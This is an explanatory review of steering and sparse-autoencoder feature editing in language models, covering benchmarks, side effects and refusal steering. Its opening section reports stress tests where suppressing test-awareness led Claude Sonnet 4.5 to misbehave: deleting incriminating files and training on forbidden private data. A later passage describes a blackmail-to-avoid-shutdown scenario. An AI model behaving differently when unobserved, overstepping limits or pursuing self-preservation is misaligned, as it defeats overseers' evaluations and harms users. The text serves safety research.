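Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested affected its results. One test had 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to break rules in its own interest, for example by deleting evidence of its misconduct before an inspection. Without steering, the model mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved.

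The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions related to testing or unreality. Ten were features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were steering vectors from contrasting prompts. Steering away from each direction made the model mention tests less often. In some cases it also made the model misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most rates were between 0 and 5%.

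Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered it away from ten random features, with edits as large as those for the other features. These edits reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but left it at zero on a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and under some edits it misbehaved more than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The final version never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, even with its awareness suppressed. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement during training.

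In a separate set of longer, simulated conversations, suppressing either the "Fake or suspicious content" feature or a vector contrasting fictional with real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. With the feature suppressed, the model used private user data marked "Do Not Use" to train another model, while writing that this broke the rules.

The experiment doesn't establish which kind of direction is better, because the researchers scaled the features to a standard length but left the contrast vectors at their original lengths, which varied. They also found some of the features by looking for ones that resembled those vectors. The dictionary was most clearly useful for showing what had changed during training. Four of the ten features had become more active on misalignment tests, and researchers might not have thought to write contrasting prompts for all of them.

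Another possible explanation is that the edits impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual for the model when it misbehaves. The directions might also have combined awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, though neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activated the features gave evidence of this.

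Anthropic therefore checked whether the features it had found mattered without any edit. In 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, even among responses that did not mention a test. This supports the idea that awareness of tests affects behaviour without steering, but suggests these features account for only a small part of it.

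Anthropic now includes this kind of test in its assessments of new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it suppressed three contrast vectors, including one for being tested and one for being monitored. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

Stress-testing is the practical use of feature editing with the best evidence. Even a crude edit can reveal bad behaviour that a test would otherwise miss, and researchers can use random directions as a control. A test that finds no bad behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model might still recognise the test through representations the researchers did not suppress.

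### Controlling a model in use

An edit that controls a deployed model has to work on inputs nobody has checked, without harming the model's other abilities. Golden Gate Claude was a one-day demonstration and wasn't meant to be a useful product. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and found that, for every feature tested, those between −5 and 5 could influence the output without significantly damaging capabilities. That is encouraging, but a developer would also need to know that steering within this range reliably produced the desired effect.

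Emergent misalignment shows why developers may prefer to change the weights. Subtracting the toxic persona feature reduced the misalignment, but the edit would have to be applied whenever the model was used. When Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps, on little more than a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. The feature helped to explain and detect the problem, but retraining was a simpler way to fix it.

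Steering can also help during training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are steering vectors for character traits. One use is preventative steering, in which developers push the model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then remove the vector before release.

Simple arithmetic shows why adding a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning might keep a model from learning sycophancy. Suppose matching the training examples requires a strength of 5 along the sycophancy direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the developers add 5 themselves, the weights don't need to supply any, and the strength returns to 0 when the developers remove the vector. Real training is more complicated, because traits are not single numbers and the weights can learn the trait in other ways.

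*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with others in nine experiments. Each used training data that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. Both supply the unwanted trait during training. Inoculation prompting does so by explicitly asking for it, then dropping the request afterwards. Blocking the trait by erasing the directions for the unwanted concept during training did worse on average.

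Preventative steering has an advantage when a prompt can't produce the unwanted trait, for instance because the model refuses to write hate speech. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. Preventative steering worked well in two of them, while inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. Their own method, which replaces the vector with a small set of removable weights trained to produce the trait, did better still on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

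These results are the most promising for control, partly because the released model needs no editing while it runs. But the directions came from contrasting prompts rather than from a dictionary, so the results support steering in general more than feature editing.

### What a better dictionary could add

A better dictionary could give developers more specific features to edit. In GPT-4o, separate features already allow some control over whether a misaligned model recommends crimes or gets facts wrong, which a single direction for misalignment would not allow. In Mythos Preview, separate features for a risky action and its bad connotations would let a developer strengthen the model's tendency to object without also making the action more likely.

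Removing a feature has no effect where the feature is inactive, so if a feature responded only to deceptive statements, developers could remove it to change those statements without affecting other text. A steering vector affects all the text unless someone adds a rule for when to use it.

Feature splitting and absorption limit what removing a feature can achieve in current dictionaries. Removing one of Claude 3 Sonnet's eleven San Francisco features might leave most of the concept in place, and removing a general deception feature would not prevent a lie that activates only a more specific deception feature.

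Knowing which features usually occur together might allow less extreme edits. If a single feature has to be set to an extreme value because the features that usually occur with it are inactive, researchers could try raising the whole group to ordinary strengths. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced Claude's "Texas" features with the "California" features from another prompt.

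Some of the improvement may not require a new dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen kept an existing dictionary for Gemma 2 but labelled its features using posts that people had tagged by topic on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also selected features likely to affect the output and chose a separate strength for each. Steering worked much better than an earlier evaluation had suggested, so part of the difficulty was choosing which feature to edit and by how much.

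## How does feature editing compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

A developer who wants a model to mention a bridge can ask it to, or fine-tune it on texts about bridges. For everyday control, feature editing has to compete with both. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark to compare the methods directly. Prompting scored highest by a clear margin, and features from sparse autoencoders scored less than a fifth as high.

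### The AxBench scores

AxBench uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model has to work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. There are 500 concepts for each layer studied. They are existing labels of features in Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, so every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it.

An AI judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for fluency (f) and for following the instruction (i). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

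score = 3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/i)

Jørgensen and Hansen raised an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then warned about drinking too much. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. When they raised a China feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. That answer was rated 2, 1 and 0. The harmonic mean approaches zero as any one rating does, so the answer scored 0, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 1. Using the harmonic mean prevents a method from scoring well by inserting the concept and ignoring the question.

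| Method | Average, both models | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trains a small adjustment to the activations) | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-of-means steering vector | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

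For prompting, the researchers had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it before the question. They trained LoReFT, LoRA and the steering vectors on example texts about the concept. A method would average 0.165 if 11% of its answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

Prompting's score also rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the features' scores hardly changed. If that pattern continues, the gap between the two methods would be wider on today's much more capable models.

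ReFT-r1, a method that learns one direction for each concept from labelled examples, scored 0.630 at layer 20, slightly more than LoRA, and 0.401 at layer 31. A single direction can therefore steer fairly well if it is the right one, which suggests that adding only one direction was not the problem. The feature labels may instead have matched many concepts with the wrong features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels were shallow.

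They also ignored the labels and picked the feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features scored 0.186 and 0.143, about the same as before, so the feature that best detects a concept can evidently be poor at making the model produce it.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, made this distinction precise. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most according to the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they raised the feature sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that the model then ranked highest. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, then

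output score ≈ (1 − r/V) × p

The first factor is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is practically the token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Raising it moderately had no visible effect on the topic. Raising it further made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the concept of hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers raised it, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

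The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of both models. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

However, later layers can be harder to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded features that had almost no effect on the output, then tested the rest at a range of strengths. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 failed to respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% in layer 36.

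When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the AxBench score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over their own unfiltered features. The twofold to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published scores.

Their scores are also more lenient than the originals. They used a different AI judge and averaged each rating over several answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the question, so it is rated 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for answering the question. Another fluent answer omits the concept but answers the question, so its ratings are 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2, although neither answer includes the concept and also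 answers the question.

The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. That is reasonable for testing whether good features exist, but a developer who needs a particular concept can't replace it with another that has a better feature.

Filtering is at least feasible. Each output score took about six seconds to compute on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day, and scoring one with a million features would take about ten weeks.

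### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels, looking for features that were active throughout Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag and rarely active in other posts. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They then tested each feature on 20 instructions at strengths from 100 to 575, using some of the answers to choose a strength and others to score it.

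On the 9-billion-parameter model, features from several of the eleven forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (around 0.6), but below prompting. On the concept rating alone, they nearly matched prompting, so most of the gap came from answers that were less fluent and followed the instruction less closely.

The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to features than it looks. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. The LoRA results come from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have improved if the researchers had trained it on the tags. AxBench already chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as using one strength for all features. The choice of strength therefore can't explain as much of the gain as they suggest.

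The reason for the improvement is not entirely clear. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the new labels can't fully explain the improvement. The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so its success may depend on the model or the dictionary.

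The judge scored some outputs too low. For example, when a feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Such errors lower the scores of features that express a concept indirectly. They are less likely to affect prompting, because a prompt that explicitly asks for a concept is more likely to produce an obvious mention.

### Combining many features

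AxBench edits one feature at a time, but dictionaries often split a concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that compare activations on wanted and unwanted outputs, select the features that differ most, and add up their directions. It tests between 100 and 1,500 features at once.

Adding more features did not keep improving the results. In another test, the researchers kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these sets worked better than the original top 100, so the top 100 were not the best combination. The researchers suspected that the ranking missed some features when a concept was split across several, and they improved most results slightly by adding features that pointed in similar directions to the top ones.

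The comparison with ordinary steering vectors made from the same kind of contrasting examples is more encouraging. The researchers tested two models on three tasks: handling conflicting information, controlling sentiment and avoiding toxic text. In five of the six combinations of model and task, all four methods of selecting features beat the ordinary vector even before the improvement. On Llama 2 7B, for example, the vector produced the wanted sentiment 45% of the time, while the feature-based methods ranged from 45% to 66%. Dictionaries may help by removing irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples. The experiments did not include prompting or fine-tuning, so they can't show whether features would close the larger gap found by AxBench.

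### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. The objection is sound if we are testing whether features represent the concepts in their labels. A feature could represent baseball perfectly and still steer the model less well than a prompt, because forcing it on at every token puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. But for a developer choosing a method, the training is a good reason to use prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and call feature steering "controlled damage" that is less useful in production.

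Comparing feature editing with fine-tuning raises a different question of fairness, because LoRA learns from labelled examples and sparse autoencoders do not. But the best feature results also relied on labelled data, such as Stack Exchange tags. Chris Potts, who worked on AxBench, makes a similar point in *Methodological disaster zone*, the notes to his June 2026 rap song about the dispute. He argues that supervision tends to enter work with autoencoders through curated training data and researchers adjusting the set-up until they get the results they expect.

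Potts also estimates that the computing needed to reproduce Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000 for training alone, and thinks that thousands or even millions of small supervised models could cost less than one large autoencoder. The training cost doesn't matter to people using a dictionary that is already public, but it does to a company deciding whether to train dictionaries for each new model, particularly if it already knows which concepts it wants to control.

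### Why a description can miss the effect

Texts that activate a feature mainly reveal what its encoder reads, whereas an edit adds the decoder's direction d. A small edit of size a changes the model's token scores by approximately

a × Jd

where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the output. The encoder's weights do not appear in this expression. Later layers determine what the edit does, and a description based on activating texts contains no direct information about them.

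The two sides are related, because the autoencoder has to roughly reconstruct its input, but the relation can be loose. Arad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues in which the quality of features' descriptions had a weak *negative* correlation with their causal role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite a similar finding by Huang and colleagues that even high-confidence explanations of neurons had little causal effect.

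In the Anthropic study *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two features were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both activated on text about green and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

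To find out why, the researchers looked at the later features that each one connects to. They ranked the connections by virtual weight, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together. The green feature that mattered connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green". The other green feature connected to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours, so the researchers predicted that it would matter for a question about hex codes. When they suppressed this feature and asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

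### Predicting which feature will work

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike but of which only one changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. If the right feature came in position r out of n, its normalised rank was

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

Coming second out of four gives ⅓, for example. A perfect ranking gives 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

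| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, Claude did barely better than chance. Adding the connections helped, but it only moved the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to 2.1 in a group of four, so an auditor would still have to test several candidates. The researchers present the results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. They also chose features that looked alike, so the test can't measure how often ordinary descriptions would lead someone to the wrong feature.

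The same method helped with a safety test in which an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses. The researchers tested whether raising any of several features related to desperation would lead to blackmail. One connected to features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Only raising the first caused blackmail. Someone who had tried only one of the others could have wrongly concluded that desperation did not affect the model's behaviour.

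### One feature at different strengths

A feature that passes a steering test at one strength may have a different effect at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates when the model points out that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Without any edit, 97% of the model's answers to questions about its interests contained such a disclaimer. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, by about a quarter of their typical length, the share fell to 61%. But the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The model had not broken down, since its answers were still fluent and almost as varied as before.

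Nothing in the activating texts could have predicted the change of voice, because no text gives a feature a negative strength.

The evidence from Qwen3 1.7B is weaker. Disclaimers became rarer when the researchers strongly increased or decreased a similar feature. With a moderate increase, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked features and found no other coherent switch. Such switches may be uncommon, or they may happen at strengths where this model's writing has already broken down. Developers should still test features at several strengths, because doing so takes few resources.

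### When editing is worth having

Developers who want to add a topic or tone to ordinary answers should start with a prompt. If that fails and they have good examples, they can then try fine-tuning or a direction learned from the examples. AxBench measures this kind of task, but its results don't cover several other tasks for which a prompt is a poor substitute for feature editing.

Stress-testing is one use where feature editing has an advantage over prompting. Telling a model that a scenario is real may make it more suspicious, and the assurance becomes part of the test. Editing a feature leaves the prompt unchanged. For stress-testing, the edited model also doesn't have to write as well as a prompted one.

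Editing can also test an explanation in a way that prompting can't. Swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones intervenes at a single step, whereas asking the model about California changes everything that follows from the question. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly see the causal evidence from steering as a reason for researchers to keep using autoencoders, even if developers do not.

Prompts are less useful when a model refuses to show a trait researchers need to produce, as in some of the preventative steering experiments, or when it has not learned to follow instructions, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

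A feature dictionary has its clearest advantage over prompting and fine-tuning when nobody knows in advance which concept to target. Writing a prompt or a set of training examples requires someone to name the concept first. Researchers found GPT-4o's toxic persona feature without doing so, and because they chose it by its effect, they did not have to rely on its label either.

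## What else changes when a feature is edited?

The case for controlling a model through its features assumes that people can change one feature and leave the others alone. In the toy model's pentagon, with its bias of −0.31, this depends on the strength of the edit. Suppose no feature is active, and someone adds a multiple of A's direction:

| Units of A added | Reading of each neighbour (B and E) | Output for A | Output for each neighbour |
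|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 4.69 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 9.69 | 2.78 |

A one-unit edit to feature A leaves its two neighbours exactly at the threshold, so they stay off. A two-unit edit raises their readings to 0.62, and both switch on. Because the bias cancels only a fixed amount of interference, the neighbours' outputs grow relative to A's as the edit gets larger. Each neighbour's output is 18% of A's at two units and 29% at ten.

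The toy network learned its bias from features that never exceeded 1. Language models also learn from ordinary activations, but Templeton and colleagues usually had to raise a feature above its ordinary maximum when editing it. At such strengths, any protection the model has learned against interference may not be enough.

### Estimating a side effect

An edit also affects features in later layers. Suppose the edit adds α units of a direction d, and u is the activation of some later feature. Then

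change in u ≈ α × (∇u · d)

The gradient ∇u gives the rate at which u, a later feature's activation, changes with each entry in the edited activations. Its dot product with the edited direction d is the later feature's sensitivity along that direction. With a sensitivity of 0.1, an edit of strength 3 would raise the feature's activation by about 0.3. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses this formula to explain why an edit should spread further when many later features are sensitive to its direction.

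The sensitivity depends on the rest of the activations, so the same edit can have different side effects on different prompts. The formula is also reliable only for small edits. In the pentagon, B's sensitivity to A's direction is zero below the threshold and 0.31 above it. If nothing is active initially, the formula predicts that no edit will switch B on, however strong it is. A developer therefore can't predict a strong edit's side effects by scaling up those of a weak one.

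### Editing features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers varied the strength of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, taken from the dictionary of 34 million features. They found little damage to the model's abilities at strengths between −5 and 5, but scores on two knowledge tests fell sharply outside that range.

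Edits within the range still had effects that one would not expect from the labels. Moving a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-abortion answers much more often, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points. A feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

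The immigration result may come from an association the model learned rather than a fault in the dictionary. In American politics, people who oppose abortion are more likely to favour restricting immigration, and a model that predicts text would learn this. The edit may have led the model to answer as such a person would, much as turning on "Texas" leads to "Austin". In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of feature edits. This also suggests that the association comes from the model, because a prompt doesn't add a dictionary direction to the activations.

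Some edits reduced more than one kind of bias. Raising a feature called "Multiple perspectives and balance" from its normal level to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, and accuracy on the bias test held up. Raising a similar feature for neutrality also reduced bias, but may have slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers tested only 29 of the dictionary's millions of features and estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so they could have missed small side effects.

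### Strengthening refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found larger losses when they tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers raised the activations of candidates from this group and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests. They then fixed its activation at 10 or 12 and compared the results with those of a system prompt asking the model to consider safety.

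| Measure | Unedited | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

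The refusals come from Wild Guard, a set of requests that includes safe ones worded to look suspicious, so some extra refusals of safe requests are unsurprising. The loss of ability is harder to explain, because the researchers found no refusals among the edited model's answers to the knowledge and mathematics questions. On MMLU, a four-option test, the model became much more likely to choose C. It also lost accuracy in subjects unrelated to harm, including mathematics.

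The researchers kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the loss of accuracy did not come from replacing the activations with an imperfect copy. To test whether it came from a conflict between safety and ability, they raised a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could reduce accuracy even more than raising the refusal feature did, so the problem isn't specific to refusal. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of unsafe requests also rose, from 60% to 80%, while the mathematics score fell from 79% to 61%.

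Feature editing did poorly as a safety measure in these experiments, but the dictionary for Phi-3 Mini had only 24,576 features, and the edit applied to safe and unsafe requests alike. Other methods also have side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" to mean that changing one safety behaviour unintentionally changes others. It cites evidence that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make a model less safe, and that training on human feedback can make it more sycophantic. Still, in the Phi-3 Mini experiment, the system prompt left general ability almost intact and blocked attacks over several turns slightly better than the strongest edit.

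### Why strong edits do so much damage

Part of the damage follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose each unit of steering raises the score of "bridge" by 2 and the score of "fog" by 1, and leaves all other words unchanged. Before steering, "bridge" has a probability of 1%, "fog" has 9%, and all other words together have 90%. Each word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so "fog" rises to about 32% at a strength a little above 2, then falls as the probability of "bridge" keeps growing. At a strength of 5, "bridge" has 94% and "fog" has 6%, even though the score of "fog" has kept rising.

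*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified language model. The theorem covers steering vectors made from contrasting examples and assumes that every concept is a separate set of tokens. As steering strength increases, the probability of words related to the target concept peaks later than that of unrelated words. At some strengths, therefore, the model favours the concept but can still produce a variety of words. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on very few tokens, which fits the repetition that Templeton and colleagues saw at extreme strengths. Experiments on eleven language models support the theory.

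According to the theory, the best strength also varies with the prompt. Anthropic found the same usable range for all 29 features, but it averaged its results over many questions, so a strength within that range could still be too high for some questions.

Strong edits can also weaken every other feature, including those perpendicular to the edited one. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a roughly constant length before each block. If an edit is perpendicular to the original activations and just as long, the combined length is √2 times the original, so rescaling makes every other feature 29% weaker. If the edit is three times as long as the original activations, the other features become 68% weaker. The model then has less information about the question it is supposed to answer.

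### Predicting side effects before an edit

If some features have fewer side effects than others, developers would like to identify them without testing every one. Duan took 300 features from each of four models and added one unit of each feature's direction at the last token of Wikipedia passages that activated the feature strongly, barely, or not at all.

The study measures side effects in two ways. Stability is how consistently the edit pushes the model's token scores in one direction:

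stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

Here Δᵢ is the change in all the token scores on passage i, and Δ̄ is the average change over the passages. A stability of 1 means that the edit always moves the scores along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in token scores. Without this division, an edit could appear to have few side effects just because it had little effect overall.

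Duan tried to predict these measures from statistics that require no editing, such as how closely other feature directions cluster around the chosen one, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the token scores. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with a version of stability that penalises reversed effects, and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features affected. Predictions were weakest for Gemma 2 2B, where stability as defined above was essentially unpredictable (correlation 0.03).

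The more practical test was whether the predictions could be used to pick good features. Duan ranked features the predictor had not seen, then compared, on new passages, those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy groups | Collateral spread, clean and messy groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
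| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced collateral spread by about a quarter but did not make the effects more consistent. The improvement in Gemma was about 4% and may partly reflect a difference in the size of the edits' effects. Even in GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral spread faded when Duan doubled the edit's strength.

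The best predictor of side effects also differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was crowding among the feature directions, as expected from the pentagon. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of collateral spread was the direction's immediate effect on token scores. A developer would therefore need to fit a new predictor for each model, and perhaps for each dictionary. When Duan switched Llama to a dictionary four times as large, side effects remained predictable, but the benefits of screening became less reliable.

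The stability scores matter more for control than the differences between groups do. In the two larger models, even the features predicted to be clean scored only about 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of nearly 80 degrees between a typical effect and the average one. A developer who knew what an edit does on one passage could therefore predict little about what it does on the next.

Collateral spread measures harm less directly. If someone turns on "Texas", a feature for saying "Austin" should change, but that change would count as collateral. The measure could also count one concept eleven times if the later dictionary splits it into eleven features.

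### The same edit in different contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined why effects vary. They removed one feature at a time from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and measured how token scores changed. Removing a given feature always moves the activations at that layer along the same line, so any variation in direction must arise later in the model.

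The researchers used three dictionaries, each with about 65,000 features, and selected features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the dictionary, 14% to 36% of the features had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The effects of the rest were less orderly. These counts depend on the researchers' cut-offs, but if the scores resemble Duan's, consistent effects would still be rare under moderately looser cut-offs.

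Features for copying and rule-following were even more variable. Only three of the 239 had a consistent direction. Yet on one task, removing nine of these features together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine comparable features left it at about 94% on average.

This variation is often appropriate. A feature that helps copy a word should promote "apple" when the prompt contains "apple" and "car" when it contains "car". But the variation undermines the idea of a feature as a control with one known effect. As Hoang and colleagues suggest, developers who want to change such an operation may need edits that adapt to the prompt.

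### One direction, four tasks

Feature editing also assumes that a stronger edit produces more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this assumption can fail completely. He trained a single steering vector that steers a language model for only one task at each of four strengths, and the task is different each time. One of the four tasks is to make the model's answers negative in tone.

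In another experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. Under the linear picture, the sum should have combined the two effects.

A few neurons are enough to show how a network could respond this way. Suppose s is the strength of an edit, and three neurons in a later layer together produce

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

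This response is 0 at a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. If it promotes gloomy words, the edit makes the model gloomy only at strengths between 1 and 3. Other neurons could respond to the same direction at higher strengths. Similarly, if x and y are the strengths of two vectors, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) stays off when one is 1 and the other is 0, but switches on when both are 1. These neurons are only an illustration, and Hewitt did not find his effects by tracing such a circuit.

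An obvious objection is that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt used an optimiser to search for vectors with these properties, and a space with thousands of dimensions contains many candidates. Similarly, an optimiser can find a faint pattern that makes an image classifier label a cat as a toaster, but that doesn't mean the classifier represents cats as toasters.

Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to consider vectors from autoencoders or contrasting examples more natural than optimised ones. He argues that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and that an average of activations is itself an odd object in such a high-dimensional space. He accepts that a good definition of naturalness might exist, but asks anyone who relies on one to state it and show that it excludes his examples.

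An edit might count as natural if it produces activations like those from ordinary text. Many feature edits would fail this test too. Anthropic raised a similar concern about its own method, which may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. The objection is therefore a more persuasive defence of the linear hypothesis than of feature editing.

Dictionary features have shown milder versions of the same behaviour, including the AI disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B and the risky code feature in Claude Mythos Preview. Those features were not found with an optimiser designed to make strength change the task, so they make Hewitt's result harder to dismiss as a curiosity, though neither switched between four separate tasks.

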